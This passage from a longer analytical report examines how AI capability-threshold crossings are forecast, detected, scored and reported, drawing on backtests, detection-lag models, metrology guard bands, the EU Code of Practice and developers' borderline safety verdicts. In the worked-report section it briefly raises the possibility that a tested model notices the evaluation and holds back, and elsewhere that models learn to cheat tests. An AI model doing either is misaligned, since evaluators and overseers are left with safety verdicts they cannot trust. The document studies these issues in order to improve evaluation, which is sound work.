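| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | **8.2** |

The method that starts from the release date and goes through PC-1 performed best. But Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, which relies on Elo ratings, for their actual forecasts, because nearly every public frontier model has an Elo rating while many lack the benchmark scores needed for PC-1.

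Their best-known forecasts are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They predicted that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% with a simple set of tools and 87% with the best elicitation. Elicitation also made a large difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 33% with the forecasters' own tools and 62% with the best public ones. They expected scores to reach 90% around March 2026 with strong elicitation and in January 2028 without it, so the choice of elicitation moved the forecast crossing by almost two years.

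Progress in 2025 roughly matched the forecast for strong elicitation. An S-shaped curve through 87% in January 2026 and 90% in March passes through about 76% in August 2025. A commenter on tdo's page put the best score that August at 75% and noted that *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress, had predicted 85% by the end of the month.

The meaning of those scores is much less clear. A reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project summarises two later findings. OpenAI said that the benchmark had flawed tests and that models had seen some of the solutions in training. METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. If that share held for a model scoring 87%, only about 43% of its solutions would be acceptable. According to the comment, the implied time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls from about 50 minutes to 8 under the maintainers'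 standard. At a doubling time of four months, that gap equals more than ten months of progress, so a forecaster could predict the benchmark scores perfectly and still be that far off about when models can do useful work.

### Would the same method win on crossing dates?

The published root mean squared errors do not show whether each method's forecasts were too high or too low. The winner's forecasts could all have been 8.2 points too low, for example, while the runner-up's were 9.5 points too low half the time and 9.5 points too high the other half. With scores rising 2 points a month, a developer relying on the winner would then have its safeguards ready 4.1 months late every time. A developer relying on the runner-up would have them ready 4.75 months late half the time and 4.75 months early the other half. If each month late counts as a loss of 10 and each month early as a loss of 1, the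 average loss is 41 for the winner and 26 for the runner-up.

The same score error also causes a larger error in the crossing date at thresholds near the top of an S-shaped curve, where the curve flattens. On the curve for strong elicitation, a forecast that is 9.5 points too high puts the crossing of 50% about 2.6 months too early and the crossing of 90% more than 5 months too early.

The ranking also depends on the test cases. When Pimpale and colleagues used each input alone to predict the scores of all models, release date had the largest error, 14.6 points. Yet the two best methods for frontier models both started from release date. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test periods were only two months long and that they have little evidence about longer ones. A developer that needs six months' notice would want a backtest at six months, with errors measured in months.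 Directional accuracy would not help, because scores at the frontier can only rise.

### When the tests lag behind

Even a perfect forecast needs a test to confirm the crossing, and the confirmation may come late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this delay. They place all dangers on one scale and take as the estimate the highest level of danger that any test detects. Tests can miss a capability but never report one that the model lacks. If r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at danger level u, then

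chance of detecting the crossing = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from the threshold to the model's true level.

Only tests between the threshold and the model's true level can reveal a crossing, because passing an easier test doesn't show that the model has crossed the threshold, and the model fails the harder ones. When the sensitivity is a constant k and the model is d units past the threshold, the chance of having detected the crossing is 1 − e^(−kd). In one of the paper's examples, the threshold is 5 and k is 0.5 for the weaker set of tests. The chance of detection is then 39% when the model reaches level 6 and 92% when it reaches level 10.

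Bova and colleagues then let the sensitivity drop to 0.1 above level 6, as if nobody had funded harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rises from 8% to about 40%. The average detection lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27 units of AI progress, because it covers only detected crossings and the tests now miss many that they would have caught late. An evaluator who compares tests by their average lag therefore also has to count the crossings they miss.

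A low estimate and a late detection are separate failures. Bias is the average gap between the estimate and the truth. Bova and colleagues call it positive, but under their formula it is negative, which means the tests underestimate the danger. The next table applies their formulas to two sets of tests, with a sensitivity of 2 for strong tests and 0.1 for weak ones.

| | Strong below the threshold, weak above | Weak below the threshold, strong above |
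|---|---|---|
| **Average estimate when the true level is 5** | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| **Chance of having detected the crossing at level 8** | 26% | over 99% |

The first set of tests tracks the model closely up to the threshold and then usually misses the crossing. The second detects nearly every crossing soon after it happens, but until then the model looks harmless, so nobody has a reason to start building safeguards. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

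The model is theoretical, and Bova and colleagues say that sensitivity is hard to infer from real evaluations. But a real lag may have occurred at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic's research threshold was crossed by mid-July, which METR considered plausible, METR's report came almost four months later. An earlier figure from Anthropic was only 1.7, because it left out new, unreleased models. Outsiders who can test only public models may face a longer lag.

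### How expert forecasts have fared

Experts can forecast capability levels directly, without fitting a curve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the start was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting, and 3 among the public.

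On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and within 12% of the other two medians. The final answer can't be lower, so the experts' median would be exactly right only if the record barely rose in the remaining seven months.

The two kinds of error can look very different. The public's forecast was only 6 minutes below the record in May, but the 3-hour threshold had been crossed almost eight months before the end of the year. The experts' median implied a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's original trend. With a doubling time of four months, the forecast for December would have been about 6.4 hours.

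Other forecasts were also too low. About a month after making forecasts for 2026, Cotra wrote that those on software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that two successive rounds of AI models exceeded its author's expectations. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

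These misses may all have the same cause, a period of unusually fast AI progress. Under the design effect from the last section, which is only a rough guide here, ten forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent ones. Adding people to the institute's panel of hundreds doesn't help, because each question still has only one answer. A forecaster who did well in 2026 may understand AI better than the others, or may always expect fast progress.

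Expecting fast progress would have been a mistake in 2025. Another commenter on tdo's page pointed out that a projection in *AI 2027* showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of that year, but the record the following April was 1.5 hours. Naam argues that such projections remain too high for real work, because horizons on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Someone who judged forecasters by those tasks could come to the opposite conclusion about who was too cautious.

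### Scoring a warning

An evaluator can grade a forecast of a crossing by asking for the probability that it will happen by each of several dates and applying a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model crosses the threshold in August. One forecaster gave probabilities of 10% by March, 30% by June, 60% by September and 80% by December. The Brier scores are 0.01, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.04, for a total of 0.30. Another forecaster gave 0%, 5%, 20% and 60% for the same dates, for a total of 0.80. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster did better. If no crossing has happened yet, the evaluator can still score the dates that have passed. But the four scores all depend on one event, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

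The evaluator should score forecasts against the best later estimate of when the crossing happened, not the date someone announced it. Otherwise, a forecaster who correctly predicted a crossing in July would lose points because the testers noticed it only in November.

A developer can also use dated probabilities to decide when to start work on safeguards. If each month without safeguards after a crossing is r times as bad as each month of having them too early, the best date to be ready is when the probability that the crossing has happened reaches 1/(1 + r), the action probability. If r is 39, this is 2.5%, which falls at the lower end of a 95% interval. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. If that level were the threshold and safeguards took six months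 to build, the developer would have had to start in February 2025, as soon as the forecast appeared. It might then have had safeguards for years before it needed them.

A second score is the notice a method gives, measured from its first alarm to the crossing. It is useful only alongside a false-alarm rate, since a method that always sounds the alarm gives unlimited notice. The evaluator can adjust each method's alarm level until all of them raise false alarms in, say, 10% of the quarters not followed by a crossing within a year. Suppose one method then gives 9, 8, 7, 7 and 6 months' notice of five past crossings, while another gives 20, 18, 12 and 2 months' notice of four and misses the fifth. The second method averages 13 months' notice for the crossings it catches, compared with 7.4 for the first. But if safeguards take six months to build, the first method gives enough notice all five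 times and the second only three times. The share of crossings with enough notice is therefore a better score than the average.

In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two to three months of its start. But when the pace had not changed, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If the prior chance of a doubling were 20% and the method caught every one, an alarm would be right 40% of the time. That is far above the action probability of 9% for a cost ratio of 10, so even an alarm this unreliable would justify precautions. The absence of an alarm would be less reassuring in practice. On real data, the method found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in 2024, just below an alarm threshold of 2.

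Few AI models have crossed a real capability threshold, so evaluators will have to test forecasting methods on lower thresholds. They could measure how much warning each method would have given before models reached time horizons of one, two and four hours, or scores of 25%, 50% and 75% on many benchmarks. These crossings are correlated, because a single new model can produce several at once. Evaluators should test each method on whole periods whose data were not used to develop it, including some when progress was slow, to avoid choosing a method that merely suited one fast year.

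## How should a result close to the threshold be reported and acted on?

Evaluators can easily report a result when an AI model fails or succeeds at nearly every task, but a result close to the threshold is harder to report. Suppose the threshold is a 40% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and the model succeeds in 12 of 40 trials, or 30%. The evaluators could report this in at least four ways.

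| Form of report | Wording for 12 successes in 40 trials |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Below the threshold |
| Estimate with an interval | 30%, with an exact 95% interval of 17% to 47% |
| Probability of a crossing | 10.5% chance that the true rate is above 40% |
| Three-way verdict | Undetermined |

Reporting only the verdict loses the most information. Evaluators would also report "below" after 4 or 15 successes, but under the assumptions behind the table's third row, the chance of a crossing would be about 1 in 50,000 after 4 successes and 39% after 15.

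The interval shows how uncertain the result is, but it can't alone settle whether to release the model. A developer who wants to release it can point out that 30% is less than 40%, and a critic can reply that 40% lies inside the interval. A probability is more useful because the developer can compare it with the action probability, but it depends on a prior belief. A figure like 10.5% also appears to account for every source of error, when it accounts only for chance.

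For a three-way verdict, the evaluators report "below" only if a model at the threshold would rarely score so low, and "above" only if it would rarely score so high. With a 40% threshold, 40 trials and a 5% limit on each kind of mistake, that means "below" for 10 successes or fewer, "above" for 22 or more, and "undetermined" for 11 to 21. A model exactly at the threshold would correctly get "undetermined" 93% of the time. But the developer still has to either apply the stricter safeguards or not, so an "undetermined" verdict is useful only if somebody has decided beforehand what the developer will do in that case.

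### How metrologists decide near a limit

Laboratories have long faced the same problem when testing products against a legal or contractual limit. The standard guide is JCGM (2012), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a group of international measurement and standards bodies. It distinguishes the limit on a product's true value from the limit that inspectors apply to the measured value. For an AI model, these correspond to the capability threshold and the action limit. Metrologists call the gap between the two limits a guard band.

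If inspectors accept items measured right up to the limit, an item measured exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of it. They can lower the risk of accepting a bad item by setting a stricter acceptance limit, which JCGM calls guarded acceptance. One rule for machined parts set the acceptance limit two standard errors inside the tolerance limit, so an accepted part had at most a 2.3% chance of being out of tolerance. That gap makes sense if accepting a bad part is about 43 times as bad as rejecting a good one. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global laboratory accreditation association ILAC, lists a newer edition of the rule with a narrower gap and a maximum risk of 5%, which implies a ratio of 19.

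Police do the reverse, which is called guarded rejection. In JCGM's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard error of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police issue tickets only at measured speeds of about 107 km/h or more. Requiring that much certainty treats one wrongful ticket as equally bad as 999 missed speeders. An evaluator who reports "not crossed" until the evidence is conclusive gives the AI model the same protection as the driver. If a missed crossing is the worse mistake, guarded acceptance is the better precedent.

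Guarded acceptance rejects some good items even when the gap is small. JCGM describes a machine that makes electrical resistors, of which 10 in 100 are out of tolerance. Inspectors who use a gap of half a standard error accept 84 of the 100, including one that is out of tolerance. They reject the other 16, but 7 of those are good.

ILAC also describes a scheme with four verdicts: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The conditional verdicts cover results within the guard band on either side of the limit. With a band of two standard errors, 12 successes in 40 would be a "conditional pass". That sounds much more reassuring than "undetermined", although the evidence is the same, so evaluators should choose the labels as carefully as the limits.

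Two features of laboratory practice suit AI evaluations poorly. ILAC lets the customer choose the decision rule, on the grounds that the customer bears the risk of a wrong verdict. An AI developer often chooses the rule for its own models, while other people bear much of the risk. JCGM also assumes that the laboratory has corrected for every significant systematic error it knows of. AI evaluators know that weak elicitation lowers scores but seldom know by how much, so a guard band of two standard errors would not account for what may be their largest error.

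### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with the EU AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers for each major risk, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached, so the boundary of that tier works as a capability threshold.

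Signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for errors in the assessment, such as those from weak elicitation, and take into account how accurate similar assessments have been. It also has to allow for later gains in capability and for safeguards that fail or that people bypass. This margin is much broader than a metrologist's guard band, which covers only the error in a current measurement.

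In the earlier example with a threshold of 50, a standard error of 3 and a cost ratio of 10, the action limit was 46. If the evaluators also believe that their elicitation falls 4 points short, and that better tools will add 2 points a month until the next assessment in three months, the limit drops to 36. It is then 14 points below the threshold, and chance error accounts for only 4 of those points.

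The chapter doesn't specify the size of the margin, except that it must be "appropriate" for the risk, so one signatory could use 4 points where another used 14. Signatories may also express their estimate of a risk in words alone, such as "moderate" or "critical". Before they put the model on the market, they must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the margin and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For a borderline result, one such condition might be a success rate above 40% with better tools.

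The rule for acting on a result is stricter than the rule for measuring it. Signatories may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards, and assess it again. Because the decision includes a margin, a result within that margin counts against the model until the signatory has better safeguards or better evidence.

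### A worked report

The figures for 12 successes in 40 trials take only a few steps to check. The exact interval runs from the rate at which 12 or more successes would have a 2.5% chance (16.6%) to the rate at which 12 or fewer would (46.5%). For the probability of a crossing, suppose the evaluators start with a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After k successes in n independent trials,

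P(true rate > threshold) = P(k or fewer successes in n + 1 trials, if the true rate equals the threshold).

The chance of 12 or fewer successes in 41 trials at a rate of 40% is 10.5%. With p = 0.105, acting and not acting have the same expected loss if a missed crossing is (1 − p)/p, or about 8.5, times as bad as a false alarm. Precautions are worthwhile if a missed crossing is worse than that.

A uniform prior here assumes, before the test, that the model has a 60% chance of being above the threshold, so it isn't neutral. The next table shows the results under other assumptions. The second and third rows use priors that carry as much weight as ten trials.

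| Assumption | Chance of a crossing | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, independent trials | 10.5% | 8.5 |
| Prior centred on 20% | 3.5% | 27 |
| Prior centred on 50% | 18% | 4.4 |
| Uniform prior, but the 40 trials are worth only 20 independent ones | 20% | 4.0 |
| Uniform prior, but better elicitation would add 5 points | 28% | 2.6 |

A developer with a cost ratio of 10 should take precautions in every row except the second. A 5-point shortfall in elicitation matters more than either change of prior, so the evaluators would learn more from a week of better prompting than from a debate about priors. The usual bell-curve approximation gives 8.4% instead of 10.5%, which raises the break-even ratio to about 11, so the same developer would not take precautions if they relied on it.

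Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting tests in which an AI model produced nothing harmful. Most of the fields concern the number of trials and the strength of the evidence, and three concern how well the result carries over to other prompts. The table below includes the fields needed for a threshold verdict, adapted to a model that sometimes succeeds. Where the example lacks a detail, the table uses an invented one.

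| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability and threat | Breaking into a company's network, by an attacker who can retry |
| Elicitation | Public tools, with prompts tuned for two weeks on separate tasks |
| Trial unit and number of trials | One attempt from a fresh start; 40 |
| Successes | 12 |
| Attempts per task and their correlation | 5 attempts at each of 8 tasks; about 0.25 |
| Exact 95% interval | 17% to 47%, before allowing for the correlation |
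| Power, if trials are independent | 84% chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 20%; 31% with a true rate of 30% |
| Cost ratio and prior | 10; uniform |
| Success rate of a model known to have the capability | Not measured |
| Claim that the evidence supports | The test does not show that the model is below the threshold |

Kaur would have the evaluators calculate the exact interval from the raw counts, then give a second interval that accounts for the correlation between attempts at the same task. With five attempts per task and a correlation of 0.25, the 40 trials provide about as much information as 20 independent ones, which is the basis for the fourth row of the previous table.

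Kaur also asks for a likelihood ratio, which needs care with a borderline result. If the acceptable rate is again half of the dangerous one, 12 successes in 40 are 1.3 times as likely at the dangerous rate of 40% as at the acceptable rate of 20%, which is very slight evidence of a crossing. With a uniform prior, the same 12 successes lower the chance of a crossing from 60% to 10.5%. Both calculations are correct, but the likelihood ratio ignores a true rate of 30%, which fits the data best. A report that gives a likelihood ratio should therefore name the two rates it compares.

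The evaluators should describe the doubts they can't quantify next to the figures. In this case, they might write that eight tasks may not represent the ways into a real network, and that the test had no active defenders, who would have made the job harder. They might add that they found no sign in the model's written reasoning that it had noticed the test, but that it could have noticed without writing so. It helps to say which way each doubt could skew the result. The lack of defenders makes the model look more dangerous than it is, but if the model noticed the test and held back, it would look safer than it is.

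The report should end by stating what happens next. With a cost ratio of 10, the stricter safeguards apply now. If the true rate is 30%, the evaluators would need about 140 independent trials for an 80% chance of clearing the model. They could therefore plan a retest with one attempt at each of 140 new tasks and keep the safeguards in place until then.

Developers already have most of the data this requires, but such reports are rare. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine documents described how strongly the trials were related.

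### Borderline verdicts at Anthropic and OpenAI

In practice, developers have mostly expressed borderline verdicts in words. Anthropic used to sort its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 mainly protects against people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 without having concluded that the model needed it. Anthropic called this a "precautionary and provisional action" because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4, though it had been for every earlier model. It did rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4, and that its sister model Claude Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3.

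This amounts to a three-way verdict in which an undetermined result triggers the safeguards by default. Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, and Opus 4 was undetermined, so the safeguards applied to Opus 4. This default was workable partly because Anthropic had started early. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began implementing the safeguards when its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them.

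Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. A large trial that Anthropic supported in a physical laboratory also gave ambiguous results. Such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

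Anthropic now has two thresholds in this area. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon. CB-2 covers help with new kinds that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts a model over CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds.

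In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the capabilities met CB-1 but not CB-2. It also acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic took protective measures against both kinds of risk, so the CB-2 verdict did not determine whether the model got extra protection.

OpenAI's verdict on Astra, described in the first section, went from "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days. Because OpenAI took precautions first, the model was not under safeguards meant for a weaker one while the verdict was uncertain.

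The public learns very little from "cannot rule out", though, because somebody could use the phrase whether they think the chance of a crossing is 2% or 60%. A developer that considers a missed crossing ten times as bad as a false alarm would act at 60% but not at 2%. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress was more informative. It put the pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and the threshold is a doubling. The odds that the pace is above the threshold are therefore not far from even, so precautions make sense for anyone who considers a missed crossing clearly worse than a false alarm.

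### When "undetermined" becomes permanent

A three-way verdict could let a developer avoid a decision indefinitely. Anthropic's account of biological risk shows how this can happen even when the developer acts in good faith. If a trial takes nine months and a new model appears every four months, evaluators never have a finished trial of the newest model.

Slow trials are still useful for confirming that current models are dangerous. If a trial shows that last year's model was above the threshold, this year's more capable model almost certainly is too. But a result below the threshold for last year's model is little evidence about this year's, so slow trials can hardly ever clear current models. A developer that waits for clearance before relaxing its safeguards may therefore never relax them.

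The default safeguards for an undetermined model affect its developer's incentive to test further. If the model runs under ordinary safeguards, the developer gains nothing from a better test, because the result could only lead to stricter ones. If stricter safeguards apply until the evidence shows that the model is below the threshold, the developer has a reason to run the 140 trials. JCGM gives a similar example from laboratories that test animals for banned steroids, where a sample over the decision limit counts as suspect and goes on to a second, confirmatory test.

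Acting on every undetermined result implies a specific judgement about how much worse it is to miss a dangerous capability than to apply safeguards unnecessarily. In the 40-trial example, safeguards would apply from 11 successes upwards. With a uniform prior, that suits someone who considers a miss between about 17 and 36 times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard. Someone who considers it 10 times as bad would start at 12 successes, so the default is slightly too cautious for them.

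The default also works only if the necessary safeguards exist and the company can afford them. Anthropic reports that it could apply ASL-3 on its own at reasonable cost, but doubts that this will hold at higher levels. It cites a report from the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". At that level, the only effective precaution may be not to build or run the model. A competitor without the same rule could then take the lead, a concern Anthropic gave as a reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. A default action therefore works well under permanent uncertainty when precautions are cheap, but mostly moves the dispute to the cost ratio when they are very expensive.

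A less demanding default is possible in some cases. When Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached its earlier research threshold, it promised a written report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That commitment, which Anthropic repeated with Opus 4.6, applies whether or not a model is judged to have reached the threshold. The reports give outsiders more to examine, but they do not stop a dangerous model from doing harm.

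Leaving it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold also makes it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that a crossing would persuade other companies and governments, but found that its own uncertainty made a weak case. Publishing a probability might be more persuasive, because a developer's estimate that its product has a one-in-three chance of helping to start a pandemic is harder for officials to ignore than a statement that the model's status is unclear.

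### One missing piece of evidence

Another objection is that a demanding threshold biases verdicts towards "not crossed". The CB-2 threshold describes a complete process in which a team designs, validates, formulates and spreads an agent. For ethical reasons, no developer will test the whole process. Evaluators need evidence for every step to report a crossing, so doubt about a single step is enough for a verdict of "not crossed", even though missing a real crossing could be catastrophic.

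Suppose the evaluators think there is an 80% chance that the model can provide what is needed at each of the four steps, and that the steps are independent. The chance that it can do so at all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The model has therefore probably not crossed the threshold, but a developer with a cost ratio of 10 should act on any probability above 9%. Even a 55% chance at each step gives 9.2% overall, which is just enough to act on. If the same doubt affects several steps, the overall chance is higher than these figures. An evaluator who reports the overall probability can't dismiss the risk because one step is uncertain, since the probability already accounts for that uncertainty.

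These step-by-step probabilities would rest mostly on expert judgment, but intermediate warning levels rely on it less. A developer could set them at results it can measure ethically, such as how much faster novices complete a harmless version of one step, or how often an expert has to correct the model's plan. Each level would trigger some extra protection, so partial evidence would count in favour of acting.

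In the hacking example, the warning levels could be 20% and 30%, with the main threshold at 40%. After 12 successes in 40, with a uniform prior, the chance that the true rate is above each level is as follows.

| Level | Chance that the model is above it | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First warning, 20% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Second warning, 30% | 54% | 0.9 |
| Main threshold, 40% | 10.5% | 8.5 |

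A developer that considers both mistakes equally bad at the warning levels would take the precautions for both, whatever it decided about the main threshold. A borderline result would then change the response by one step instead of switching all the precautions on or off.

Adding warning levels makes borderline results more common, because a model has more lines to fall near, as this one does with the second warning. Each wrong verdict should do less harm, since the precautions at neighbouring levels differ less. But a step that is easy to measure may not be the one that stops real attackers. If novices with a model finish the easy laboratory work twice as fast but still fail at the hardest part, a warning based on speed is a false alarm. The levels are therefore useful only if experts first identify which steps hold attackers back.

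### When the limit moves after the result

A developer can also avoid a borderline result by raising the threshold, and an increase of 5 percentage points could easily pass for a technical correction. If the developer saw 12 successes in 40 and then raised the threshold from 40% to 45%, the chance that the model had crossed it would fall from 10.5% to 2.9%, and the break-even cost ratio would rise from 8.5 to 33.

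In 2025, critics accused Anthropic of something like moving a threshold in response to a result. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It then treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model and announced that the model did not need ASL-4, without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. That revision came well before Opus 4, so this is not a clear case of moving a threshold in response to a result. But it shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a claim that a model falls below a threshold without a detailed public description of the level above it.

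Anthropic made another change on 14 May 2025, the same month it released Opus 4. It amended a footnote so that its security no longer has to withstand sophisticated insiders, and called the revision minor. The change affected the safeguards, not the capability threshold, but the effect on the public is similar because crossing the threshold then triggers less protection.

A developer can revise its policy often and still be acting in good faith. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and one of the changes made the research threshold clearer. A rule against all changes would lock in bad tests, such as one that models have learned to cheat on. Laboratories fix the decision rule for each measurement but can change it between measurements. ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before measuring, because the same measurement can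 pass with one guard band and fail with another. The laboratory then has to state the rule in its report.

A developer could adopt the same practice by publishing the test, the action limit and the default before each evaluation. Kaur recommends a public record of this kind that includes the decision criteria. If the developer later changes the limit, it could apply a stricter one immediately but a looser one only to models it has not yet tested. It could also publish the verdict under both the old and new limits, which would take no extra effort. Anthropic's board must currently approve changes to the policy, and the company records them in a changelog. But the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders can see that a threshold has changed but may have no time to object beforehand.

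Someone outside a company also needs to check that it follows the rules it sets for itself. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has judged to be over its automated-research threshold. If Anthropic wrongly judges a model to be below that threshold, it no longer has to let anyone check that judgment, although the trust that helps oversee the company can still ask for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive has already approved the report, and many of the models it covers are in public use.

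Under the EU chapter, signatories must offer independent evaluators free access to their most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similar to or safer than one already assessed. Signatories can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. This evaluation happens after release, so it can correct a verdict but not prevent the first weeks of exposure.

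In borderline cases, it would be better to trigger outside review whenever the verdict is undetermined, or whenever the estimated chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds a limit the developer published beforehand. With a limit of 2%, the model with 12 successes in 40 would qualify for review under every assumption in the worked example, including the one that would otherwise have cleared it for a developer with a cost ratio of 10.
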